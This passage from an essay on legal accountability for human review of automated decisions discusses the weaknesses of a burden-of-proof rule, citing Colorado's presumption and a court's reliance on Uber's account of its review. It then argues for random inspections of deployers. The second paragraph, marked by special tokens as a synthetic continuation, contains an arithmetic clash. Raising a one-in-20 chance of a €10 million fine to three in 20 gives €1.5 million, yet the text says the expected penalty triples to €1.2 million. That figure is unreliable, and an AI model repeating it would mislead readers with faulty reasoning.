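But a burden-of-proof rule has drawbacks. Honest employers who keep few records will lose some cases they deserve to win, as under Colorado's presumption. Dishonest or careless employers may produce impressive paperwork, such as records in which a manager has pasted a template reason into every decision. A court that accepts such records at face value repeats the District Court's mistake of relying on Uber's description of its review. Courts should ask for evidence that is harder to manufacture, such as cases where the reviewer changed the result after hearing from the person affected, or the results of a test that checked whether reviewers caught deliberately planted errors.

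The rule also doesn't help when nobody brings a case, and the calculation put the chance of a case at one in 20. Regulators can raise that chance by inspecting deployers at random. If inspections raised it to three in 20, the expected penalty would triple again, to €1.2 million, with the fine still at €10 million. Inspectors could also find a sham process in its first year, when far fewer people would need compensation.
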